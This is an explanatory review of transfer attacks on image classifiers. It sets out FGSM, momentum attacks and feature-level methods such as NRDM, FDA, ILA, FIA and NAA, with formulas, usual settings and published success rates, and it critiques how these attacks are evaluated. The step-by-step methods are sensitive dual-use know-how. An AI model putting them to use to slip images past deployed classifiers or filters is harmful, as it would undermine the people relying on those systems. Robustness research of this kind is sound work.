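# Feature-level transfer attacks on image classifiers and the weighting of neurons by attribution

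## What a transfer attack is and what a test of it measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "robin". It is now nearly always a neural network. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can make the network return a wrong label, even when a person sees no difference. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker normally needs the network's parameters and the gradients computed from them. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks access to the parameters of the target model, so they make the adversarial example on a different classifier with open parameters, called the local model, and then submit it unchanged to the target.

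Transfer attacks work fairly often. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute this to different networks learning similar decision boundaries around the same image. Developers can use such attacks on their own classifiers to find weaknesses before release. In a feature-level transfer attack, the attacker disrupts the activations in the middle of the local model instead of targeting its final answer. In attribution-based versions, the attacker first estimates how much each activation contributes to the correct answer and weights it accordingly.

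### From pixels to a label

The network receives an image as an array of integers from 0 to 255, with dimensions of width by height by three colour channels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size in these tests, contains 268,203 integers.

The network passes this array through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new array from the one before. The array of activations that a layer produces for an image is that layer's feature map. Like the image, a feature map has a height and a width, but it usually has many more than three channels, and each channel responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. A neuron is one entry of the feature map, at one position in one channel.

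The last layer produces one number per category, the logit. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind nearly all of this work, has 1,000 categories in its standard version, so an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and the label is the category with the highest. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

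where $x$ is the image and $y$ its true label. The loss is near zero when the network gives the true label a probability near one, and grows as that probability shrinks. During training, a developer lowers this loss by changing the parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises it by changing the image.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The classifier VGG-19 labelled a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but misclassified it after each pixel was changed by at most 4/255 of the full range.

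Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a single linear unit to explain why such tiny changes matter. Suppose the unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. The change to each input is capped at $\epsilon$, but the total effect grows with $n$, which here is in the hundreds of thousands. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same effect to occur. They used this argument to build an attack that needs little computation, and took its success as evidence for the argument.

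### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture, parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of these and can proceed in two ways.

One is to ask the target. In a query-based attack the attacker submits many slightly different images and works out from the answers which changes help. Some of these attacks use the scores that the target returns, others only the label. The other way is the transfer attack, which needs no contact with the target at all until the finished image goes in. (Guo and colleagues also describe a grey-box setting in between, where the attacker knows the architecture, say, but not the parameters.)

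Two papers recur in most work on feature-level attacks with weighted neurons. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack FIA, and *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, NAA. Both papers dismiss query-based attacks as impractical on the grounds that a real service would not allow so many queries, but neither tests this claim. A classifier that withstands a transfer attack may still fail against an attacker who can query it or read its gradients, so a low transfer success rate does not show that the classifier is robust.

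In the usual tests, the attacker also has more of an advantage than "black-box" suggests, because the local and target models are both ImageNet classifiers with the same list of categories. An attacker facing a proprietary system may not have a local model so similar to the target.

The attacks described here are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, is harder.

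### The optimisation problem and three ways to solve it

The attacker looks for the image that raises the loss most while staying close to the original:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; J(x^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Solving the problem requires gradients of $J$, and computing them requires the network's parameters. The target's parameters are hidden, so the attacker solves the problem on the local model. This calculation doesn't use the target, so any success against the target is a side effect of attacking the local model.

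The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which some papers write as 16/255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept to 16 or less because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all. When Dong and colleagues varied the budget from 1 to 40, success against an unseen network grew roughly in line with the budget, so success rates at different budgets are not comparable.

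The simplest solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the whole budget, up or down:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Kurakin and colleagues repeated this with small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time. This is the iterated version, I-FGSM:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\big)\big\}.$$

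The Clip function pulls every pixel value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and into the range from 0 to 255.

Dong and colleagues then added momentum, which gives MI-FGSM (some papers call it MIM). The attacker keeps a running sum $g$ of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps in the direction of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

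Each gradient is divided by its own total size because gradients vary a lot in scale from step to step, and a few large ones would otherwise dominate the sum. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that success on unseen networks peaked around 1.

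The usual settings are a budget of 16, a step size of 1.6, 10 steps and a decay factor of 1. The step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the last one.

I-FGSM is a very strong attack on the local model but a weak one on other models. Each step greedily follows the local model's gradient, so the attack tends to end at an image that this particular network misclassifies. Other networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries, and they often classify the same image correctly.

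An attack's white-box and transfer success rates can differ widely. In the February 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, VGG-16. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM had nearly equal success rates on ResNet-50, at 99.6% and 99.9%, but differed by 21 points on VGG-16, at 36.5% and 57.9%. Single-step FGSM succeeded with only 49.2% of the images on ResNet-50, yet its 54.6% on VGG-16 was well above I-FGSM's rate.

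Dong and colleagues had seen this pattern in 2017 with other networks. They also found that as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen networks fell gradually, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. This is fairly direct evidence that, without momentum, the extra steps themselves lower success on unseen networks.

### What a success rate counts

The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the tested model mislabels. In symbols, for a set $A$ of adversarial examples $x_i^{adv}$ with true labels $y_i$ and a tested model $f$,

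$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When the tested model is the local model, this is the white-box success rate.

The formula counts every mistake, including those the model would have made on the original image. A target that mislabels 20% of the clean images therefore shows a success rate of 20% with no attack at all. Testing only on images that the targets classify correctly avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, one from each category, all of which their seven networks classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect clean accuracy for "all of the attacking models", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers the hardened targets in their tables.

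*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a second definition, the "fooling rate", which is the percentage of adversarial examples successful on the local model that also succeed on the target. If 500 of 1,000 images succeed on the local model, and 400 of those 500, and no others, succeed on the target, the success rate is 40% and the fooling rate is 80%. The two figures are nearly equal for attacks that almost always succeed on the local model, but they can differ widely for single-step FGSM.

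Most papers use one of two sets of 1,000 images, so each image accounts for a tenth of a percentage point in the results. Dong and colleagues used the first, a sample from the ImageNet validation set. The second, called the ImageNet-compatible dataset, has images of 299 by 299 pixels with true labels and, for targeted attacks, target labels. Wang and colleagues used it for FIA, and the 2026 benchmark also uses it, with the images shrunk to 224 by 224. Zhang and colleagues say that they follow the FIA paper's data, but they describe a random sample from the validation set. The difference is probably small, but it's a reason not to copy a number from one paper's table into another's.

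The choice of target matters far more than the choice of images, especially whether the target was adversarially trained, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on the ordinary network and transferred to the adversarially trained one produced an error rate of 19.6%, so the transfer attack did slightly better than the direct one.

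Later developers responded with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made from several other networks as well as from itself. This defense is designed to counter transfer attacks, and it works against the simpler ones. Dong and colleagues' MI-FGSM examples, made from the network Inception-v3, succeeded 48.8% of the time on the ordinary network Inception-v4 and 7.8% of the time on a hardened version of Inception-ResNet-v2. The hardened targets have names such as Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub>. Zhang and colleagues call them "ensembles" of adversarially trained models, but Dong and colleagues use the same labels for individual networks that went through ensemble adversarial training.

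### The steps of a feature-level test

A feature-level attack updates the pixels as MI-FGSM does but uses a different loss. The tests in the FIA and NAA papers follow the same order.

1. **Choose the local model and a layer in it.** The layer fixes which feature map the attacker will damage. Zhang and colleagues used four local models in turn and took a layer near the middle of each.

2. **Compute the neuron weights.** For each neuron $j$ in that layer, the attacker estimates a weight $w_j$: positive if the neuron supports the correct label, negative if it counts against it. Both FIA and NAA do this once per image, from altered copies of the clean picture, and then hold the weights fixed. (Older feature-level attacks are cruder. One called NRDM distorts the whole feature map without asking what each neuron does. Another, the Feature Disruptive Attack or FDA, estimates only the sign, by whether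 an activation lies above or below the mean across channels.)

3. **Make the perturbation.** With $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, the basic loss is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j \, a_j(x^{adv})$. The attacker wants this sum to go down, so that helpful activations shrink and harmful ones grow, and the update therefore subtracts the step where MI-FGSM adds it. Budget, number of steps and decay factor stay at their usual values.

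4. **Test the finished images on unseen targets.** Zhang and colleagues ran the images from each local model through nine networks, four ordinary and five adversarially trained. One of the nine was the local model itself, which gives the white-box success rate; the other eight measure transfer. "Unseen" ought to cover tuning too. If the tester picks the layer by looking at the target's mistakes, the target has in effect become part of the attack.

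5. **Compare with other attacks on the same images, at the same budget.** Plain MI-FGSM belongs in every comparison, because it moves the pixels in the same way and differs only in the loss. It can't show whether the weights are any good, though, since a feature-level attack with poor weights might beat it as well. For that the tester needs a rival feature-level attack with the same local model, layer, form of loss and number of steps, and different weights.

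## Attacking intermediate features without weighting them

Several feature-level attacks damage a middle layer of the local model without first estimating how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer.

### The case for a middle layer

The usual argument is that networks trained on the same task learn similar features in their middle layers and differ more in their last layers. In the FIA paper, Wang and colleagues describe the early layers as building a basic set of features tied to the data, and the last layers as adapting those features to one particular model. The middle layers already separate the classes well but, on this account, depend little on the architecture. An attack that damages middle-layer features should therefore damage features that the target model also relies on.

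*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Yosinski and colleagues, who proposed that features carry over between networks with different architectures. (Hyperspectral images record many more bands of light than photographs do.) Liu and colleagues add the premise that the further apart two images are in a network's middle features, the further apart the network's outputs for them tend to be.

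*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) gives a different argument. The perturbation budget caps the change to each pixel but not the change to features inside the network. Two perturbations of the same size in pixels can therefore change a feature map by very different amounts, so the attacker can look for one that changes it a lot without making the image look any worse.

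Some evidence also suggests that attacks on the output leave much of the feature information intact. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given feature map. When they inverted the features of attacked images that a network had misclassified, the results closely resembled inversions of the clean images. They also measured the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way, between clean and attacked features just before the classification layer. On ResNet-152, the distance was 0.37 to 0.60 for three versions of PGD, an iterated attack much like I-FGSM, and 0.81 for their own feature-level attack. The gap was much smaller on Inception-v3, where the distance was 0.41 to 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for their attack.

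These white-box measurements suggest that attacking the output leaves many features intact, but they can't show whether disrupting those features helps against a different network.

### Five attacks and what each counts as damage

Write $F_l(x)$ for the feature map that layer $l$ of the local model produces for image $x$.

TAP, short for Transferable Adversarial Perturbations, came from Zhou and colleagues in 2018. It keeps the cross-entropy loss and adds two terms. In the form that Gu and colleagues give, with the notation adapted, the attacker maximises

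$$J(x^{adv}, y) + \lambda \sum_{l \in D} \big\| T(F_l(x)) - T(F_l(x^{adv})) \big\|_2^2 + \eta \sum_i \big| R_i(x^{adv} - x) \big| ,$$

where $D$ is a set of layers and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the added terms. The function $T$ compresses large activations, so that a few of them don't dominate the distance. $R_i$ is the value at pixel $i$ after a smoothing filter has averaged the perturbation with its surroundings. If neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, the changes cancel in that average, so a large last term requires a perturbation that varies smoothly across the image. TAP's feature term counts any change at any of the chosen layers as damage, whichever way the activation moves.

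NRDM, a simpler attack from *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018), maximises the mean squared difference between $F_l(x^{adv})$ and $F_l(x)$ at a single layer, without using the true label. Naseer and colleagues used layer conv3.3 of VGG-16 and found that adding more layers took a lot of computation without notably raising success. They transform the image slightly before the first step because the distance is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero.

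FDA, the attack of Ganeshan and colleagues, splits the neurons by the mean activation across channels, $C_j$, which the attacker takes from the clean image at each position. Neurons above it count as supporting the current prediction, and the rest as not supporting it. With $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, the attacker raises

$$\log \big\| \{a_j(x^{adv}) : a_j(x) < C_j\} \big\|_2 \; - \; \log \big\| \{a_j(x^{adv}) : a_j(x) > C_j\} \big\|_2 ,$$

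summed over every non-linearity in the network. Damage here means that strong activations shrink and weak ones grow. Ganeshan and colleagues concede that a high activation does not always support the prediction, and say that the split is a usable approximation in practice. They also tried the median and found the mean across channels more effective.

ILA, the Intermediate Level Attack of Huang and colleagues, starts from an adversarial example $x'$ that some other attack has already made. The attacker records how $x'$ disturbs one layer, $\Delta' = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$, and uses this as a guide. A new image $x''$, which starts again from the clean picture, produces its own disturbance $\Delta'' = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$, and the attacker maximises the dot product

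$$\Delta'' \cdot \Delta' .$$

The guide is fixed, so this amounts to making the new disturbance as long as possible in the guide's direction. Damage is whatever the first attack did to the layer, only more of it. (This version is called ILAP. A variant, ILAF, scores length and direction separately with an adjustable balance between them, and improved on ILAP by only about one percentage point, after tuning for each model.)

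Huang and colleagues tested ILAP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They gave each attack 20 steps in total, and ILAP's 20 consisted of 10 steps of the first attack and 10 of its own. They report the target's accuracy after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With ResNet18 as the local model, I-FGSM left the network SENet18 at 44.4% accuracy, and ILAP guided by I-FGSM left it at 27.5%. ILAP's gain over MI-FGSM, which uses momentum, was smaller. MI-FGSM alone left SENet18 at 33.8%, so the gain was about 6 points on this target, and it was 7 and 9 points on the other two. In a separate test on ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the local model and Inception-v4 as the target, ILAP left the target at 16.3% accuracy and TAP left it at 21.5%, although Huang and colleagues had to rebuild TAP because its code was not public.

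The follow-ups to ILA change the guide or drop it. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) replaces the single guide with a series of feature disturbances. According to the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the attacker collects these from successive steps of the first attack and fits a linear relation between them and the classification loss. The attacker then creates a new image whose features move in the direction that this relation associates with higher loss.

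Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, object to working in two stages at all. The dot product grows with any movement along the guide, and movement sideways costs nothing, so the final disturbance inevitably strays from the guide. They found that this can make the attack weaker than it might be. Their own method, ILPD, has one stage. While computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the adversarial features with a mixture of clean and adversarial ones,

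$$F_l(x) + \gamma \big( F_l(x^{adv}) - F_l(x) \big), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 ,$$

and passes the mixture through the rest of the network to the usual output loss. The disturbance thus has to raise the loss at a fraction of its strength, which favours an effective direction, while the finished image carries it in full. ILPD has no separate measure of damage to the features, and the label still steers it through the output. It did well in the 2026 benchmark.

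### Are middle features really shared?

Several results fit the hypothesis. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* cites earlier experiments in which adversarial examples generally transferred better when they disturbed the middle layers more. When Wang and colleagues attacked different layers of Inception-v3 and VGG-16 in turn, the attacks on the middle layers transferred best.

Huang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They made a perturbation that fooled all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once, as an estimate of the direction that transfers best. They then measured the angle between the changes that this perturbation and ordinary I-FGSM caused at each layer of the local model. The angle shrank with depth, so the attack on one model more closely resembled the attack on all four in deeper layers.

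A further experiment showed that the angle affects transfer. Guiding ILAP with the all-network perturbation instead of the I-FGSM one improved transfer a lot at the early layers, where the two directions differ most, and hardly at all at the later ones.

ILAP transfers poorly from the last layers even though the angle keeps shrinking. The shared-features account would be that these layers are specific to the model, while Huang and colleagues point to the shape of the decision boundary. ILAP in effect treats the boundary as flat. In the last layer the local model's own boundary is flat, but the boundary that many networks would agree on by majority vote probably isn't, so the approximation suits the local model better than other models. To test this, they added three layers near the end of ResNet18, either purely linear or with non-linear activation functions. Transfer fell off more slowly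 in the non-linear version. The evidence is limited to I-FGSM and ILAP on small photographs, but it means that a peak in the middle layers has at least two possible explanations, which comparing layers can't tell apart.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a network's representations transfer only if the two networks' representations line up geometrically. These attacks add a perturbation directly to the activations at some layer and run the remaining layers from there. Transfer is tested by adding the same perturbation at the same layer of another network. A feature-level attack instead alters the image, from which the target computes its own activations, and uses the middle layer only in the loss. In the paper's terms, this is a data-space attack, which the paper finds can transfer.

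Their proof compares two networks that give the same output for every image but have different activations. The first is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of $H$ activations and $w$ contains the weights that turn them into an output. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^T w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. Because $Q$ cancels, an altered image harms both networks equally. But adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation (or reflection) and $\delta$ is the strongest attack of its length on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/H$. With 512 activations, the effect on the second network is typically about 4% as large as on the first, and is equally likely to help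 or harm.

The experiment agrees with the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks, differing only in random seed, on CIFAR-10. They optimised one targeted perturbation for 20 images of the same class. Image perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were made for, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations hardly transferred, even when made on several networks together. They occasionally did at the first layer tested, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

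This does rule out a literal reading of the shared-features hypothesis, on which a given neuron has the same function in every network. Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues saw signs of this in language models. The representations of independently developed models had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, but their CKA, which compares overall structure instead of matching representations entry by entry, ranged from around 0.4 to 0.99. Among models fine-tuned from the same ancestor, both measures were above 0.9, and even attacks on the activations transferred consistently.

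A feature-level attack only needs the looser kind of sharing. In the rotated pair of networks above, NRDM's distance would be the same in both because rotation preserves lengths, but FDA's split would differ because whether a neuron's activation is above the mean depends on the choice of coordinates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation, and they call their similarity measures heuristic. The hypothesis seems plausible in its loose form, but none of these experiments directly tests whether an image that damages a middle feature of one classifier damages a corresponding feature of another.

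### How a larger distance can help the right answer

Even if classifiers do share intermediate features, maximising feature distance may be the wrong objective, and an example with two neurons is enough to show why.

Suppose neuron A supports the true label, neuron B supports a rival label, and the network answers correctly as long as the margin $A - B$ is positive. On the clean image, A is 3 and B is 1. The budget allows either of two perturbations. One raises A to 6 and leaves B unchanged, while the other lowers A to 1 and raises B to 2.

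| Image | A | B | Distance from clean | FDA loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.10 | 2 |
| A raised | 6 | 1 | 3.00 | −1.79 | 5 |
| A lowered, B raised | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.69 | −1 |

An attacker who maximises distance, as in NRDM, picks the perturbation that raises A. This perturbation changes the features more, but it also increases the network's confidence in the true label. The perturbation that causes a mistake has the smaller distance. In many networks, activations in many layers also cannot fall below zero. A can fall by at most 3 here but has no fixed upper limit, so strengthening active neurons can produce more distance than silencing them.

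The other attacks are partly protected against this. TAP includes the cross-entropy loss, which favors the harmful perturbation, so the outcome depends on $\lambda$. ILA follows a guide from an attack that was already raising the loss. If that guide lowered A and raised B by half a unit each, the dot product would be −1.5 for the harmless perturbation and 1.5 for the harmful one.

FDA also gets this case right, since A lies above the mean of 2 and B below it. It goes wrong when a strongly activated neuron opposes the true label. If the clean values are still 3 and 1, but B now supports the true label and A opposes it, with a margin of $4B - A$, then the margin on the clean image is 1. Moving both neurons to 2 raises the FDA loss from −1.10 to 0, which counts as progress for the attack, but it also raises the margin to 6. FDA relies on the size of each neuron's activation, which is only a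 rough guide to what the neuron does.

Liu and colleagues propose a partial repair. They fault earlier feature-distance attacks on hyperspectral classifiers for not steering the perturbation towards weaker true-class features. Their own loss multiplies the clean features by a fixed factor before comparing. With a factor of 2, neuron A in the table would have a reference value of 6, which is 3 away from its clean activation. Lowering A to 2 widens the gap to 4, and raising it to 4 narrows the gap to 2, so at least for small changes the distance now grows only when the activation falls. But the same goes for every active neuron, including those that support a wrong label. (Liu and colleagues also weight whole channels, by their variance.)

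Wang and colleagues' second objection to plain distance is that it counts a change in a "noisy" feature as fully as a change in a feature of the object. Noisy features are faint patterns unrelated to the object that classifiers learn because they improve accuracy, and they vary from one network to the next. The attacker may therefore use much of the perturbation budget on features that the target doesn't have.

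### NRDM and FDA against momentum alone

The FIA paper includes a useful comparison. Wang and colleagues ran NRDM, FDA and plain MI-FGSM on the same 1,000 images at the usual settings. These are the success rates, in percent, for adversarial examples made on Inception-v3:

| Tested model | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (white-box) | 100.0 | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 42.4 |
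| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.8 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 29.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.7 | 31.8 | 25.5 |
| VGG-16 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| VGG-19 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 30.5 |

Moving the loss to a middle layer helps on some target models and hurts on others. On Inception-v4, NRDM gains almost 19 points over momentum, and FDA gains less than one. NRDM leads momentum by only 2 points on ResNet-152 and trails it by one image in a thousand on VGG-16. FDA does worse than momentum on all five remaining targets.

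The results across local models don't support the explanation that NRDM damages features that only related architectures share. Its largest gains from Inception-v3 are on the two targets closest to that model, but the other local models don't show the same pattern. From ResNet-152, for example, NRDM beats momentum by more than 6 points on both VGG networks and loses to it on ResNet-50, the target closest to ResNet-152.

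With VGG-16 as the source model, both feature-level attacks succeed less often than MI-FGSM on every target. The gap is widest on Inception-ResNet-v2, where NRDM succeeds on 57.1% of the images and MI-FGSM on 74.6%.

Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which raises the question of whether they tested FDA and NRDM fairly. They attacked the same layer with every feature-level method. This puts FDA at a disadvantage, since it was designed to act on every non-linearity in the network, and its figures here may understate its performance. The choice of layer is less likely to explain NRDM's results. For VGG-16 the layer was conv3.3, which Naseer and colleagues had picked for their own attack, and NRDM still did worse than momentum in every comparison. Wang and colleagues give no figures for either attack on the adversarially trained targets, having left both out of that table "because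 of their bad performance".

They also ran a more controlled test that changed only the loss. One version of the attack summed the absolute changes in the feature map without weights. Another used FIA's weighting, which multiplies each neuron's change by a gradient averaged over masked copies of the image. The unweighted version did worse in every case, by a large margin.

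## Weighting neurons by averaged gradients

FIA weights each neuron by how much the local model's score for the correct label would rise if that neuron's activation rose slightly. This is a gradient, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron in a layer. A single gradient makes a poor weight, though, so the attacker averages 30, each computed on a copy of the image with random pixels blacked out.

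### What a gradient weight does

Write $Z_y(x)$ for the logit of the true label $y$. The gradient at layer $l$ is

$$G(x) = \frac{\partial Z_y(x)}{\partial F_l(x)} ,$$

with one entry per neuron. The attacker lowers activations with positive entries and raises those with negative ones. The size matters too, since the same change to a neuron with twice the weight is worth twice as much to the attacker.

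These weights avoid FDA's mistake in the previous section, where neuron A (activation 3) opposed the true label and neuron B (activation 1) supported it. If the true-class logit is $4B - A$, the gradient weights are −1 for A and 4 for B. The attacker tries to lower the weighted sum of the activations. Moving both neurons to 2, which FDA counted as progress, raises this sum from 1 on the clean image to 6.

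The weights, however, depend only on the true-class logit. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount therefore gets a positive weight, although setting it to zero would leave the label unchanged. FIA takes the gradient of the logit itself. Cross-entropy loss falls as the true-class logit rises, so an implementation that uses the loss gradient needs to reverse the sign of the weights.

### Why one gradient is not enough

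Wang and colleagues plotted the gradients of unaltered images at a middle layer of VGG-16. The maps looked noisy, with isolated spikes and large values in regions away from the object. "Noisy" here means that many of the large values seem to have little to do with what the picture shows. The values aren't random, because the same image always gives the same gradient.

A gradient can also understate a neuron's importance. It measures the effect of a slight change, which is zero where the output has levelled off, or saturated. Suppose the true-class logit depends on a neuron's activation $a$ through $\min(a, 5)$, and $a$ is 8 on the clean image. The gradient is zero, so the neuron gets no weight, yet setting the activation to zero would lower the logit by 5. Because FIA uses the logit, it avoids the flattening that softmax causes when a probability is close to one, but saturation can still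 arise in the layers between the chosen layer and the logit.

Zhang and colleagues' main objection to FIA is saturation, but they describe it as a problem of the gradient "on the original input", whereas FIA averages gradients over masked copies. In the example, if masking pushes $a$ below 5 in 10 of the 30 copies, the gradient is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so the average is one third and the neuron gets some weight. If $a$ stays above 5 in every copy, the neuron still gets no weight, so masking reduces the problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues don't mention saturation, and justify FIA's averaging as a way to reduce the influence of noise and of features peculiar to one model. NAA, the subject of the next section, averages over copies that fade all the way to black.

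### The attack step by step

1. **Mask the image.** The attacker makes $N = 30$ copies of the clean image and sets each value in each copy to zero with probability $p$. At the usual $p = 0.3$, a copy of 299 by 299 pixels loses about 80,000 of its 268,203 values.

2. **Take the gradients.** The attacker runs each copy through the local model and computes $G$ at the chosen layer.

3. **Combine them into weights.** The attacker adds up the 30 gradients and divides by the length of the sum:

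$$w = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} G(x \odot M_n)}{\big\| \sum_{n=1}^{N} G(x \odot M_n) \big\|_2} .$$

Here $M_n$ is the mask for copy $n$, an array of zeros and ones with the same size as the image, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

4. **Minimise the weighted sum.** The attacker uses ten MI-FGSM steps to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}(x^{adv}) = \sum_j w_j \, a_j(x^{adv})$.

The division in the third step scales all the weights by the same positive number. This doesn't change the finished image because MI-FGSM already divides each gradient by its own total size, so only the signs and relative sizes of the weights matter.

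The attacker computes the weights before the first step and never updates them. This takes 40 gradient computations per image, 30 for the weights and 10 for the steps. Recomputing the weights at every step would take 310. But the weights are based on the clean image. As the features change, a neuron's influence may disappear or reverse, and the attacker keeps pushing it in the old direction. A successor called FMAA uses momentum to update the weights during the attack. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that it transferred substantially better than FIA, which suggests that fixing the weights reduces transfer.

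### How much to mask, and how often

Wang and colleagues chose the settings by varying the drop probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of copies from 5 to 40. They used Inception-v3 as the local model and tested on two ordinary and two adversarially trained targets.

The best drop probability was between 0.2 and 0.3 for the ordinary targets and around 0.1 for the adversarially trained ones. At 0.5 success fell sharply, which Wang and colleagues put down to the loss of structure in the image. They settled on 0.3 for ordinary targets and 0.1 for adversarially trained ones. (In Wang and colleagues' published code, the example command has the value 0.7, apparently the probability of keeping a pixel, so it corresponds to a drop probability of 0.3.)

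Adding more copies helped, but by less and less, as one would expect from an average. The random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 5 copies to 10 cuts it by 29%, and going from 30 to 40 cuts it by only 13%.

Choosing the drop probability by type of target gives the attacker some advantage, because it requires knowing or guessing whether the target was adversarially trained. All four targets in the tuning experiment also appear in the main results, so those results are not strictly from unseen models. The advantage is probably modest, because the best settings were similar within each type of target. A test on an unknown classifier should still fix one drop probability in advance or report results for both.

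### The loss ablation

Wang and colleagues' test of plain distance against FIA's weighting, mentioned in the previous section, also included a third loss based on the raw gradient. The attacker maximises each of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \sum_j \big| a_j(x) - a_j(x^{adv}) \big| ,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \sum_j G_j(x) \big( a_j(x) - a_j(x^{adv}) \big) ,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \sum_j w_j \big( a_j(x) - a_j(x^{adv}) \big) .$$

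$\mathcal{L}_1$ is plain distance, $\mathcal{L}_2$ uses the raw gradient of the clean image, and $\mathcal{L}_3$ uses the averaged gradient. Maximising $\mathcal{L}_3$ is the same as minimising FIA's loss, since the two differ only in sign and by a constant.

$\mathcal{L}_3$ also beat $\mathcal{L}_2$ by a large margin on every target. This comparison is more informative than the one with $\mathcal{L}_1$, the plain distance, because it changes only the source of the weights. $\mathcal{L}_1$ has no preferred direction for each neuron, and that alone could explain why it did worse than $\mathcal{L}_3$. The gap between $\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_3$ shows that gradient weights work much better when they are averaged over masked copies.

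### Results from Inception-v3

With Inception-v3 as the local model, FIA fooled Inception-v4 on 83.5% of the images, compared with 41.6% for momentum alone. On VGG-16, the rates were 71.4% for FIA and 38.6% for momentum. FIA's gain was between 33 and 42 percentage points on all six unseen ordinary targets. Its white-box success rate was slightly lower than momentum's, at 98.3% compared with 100%.

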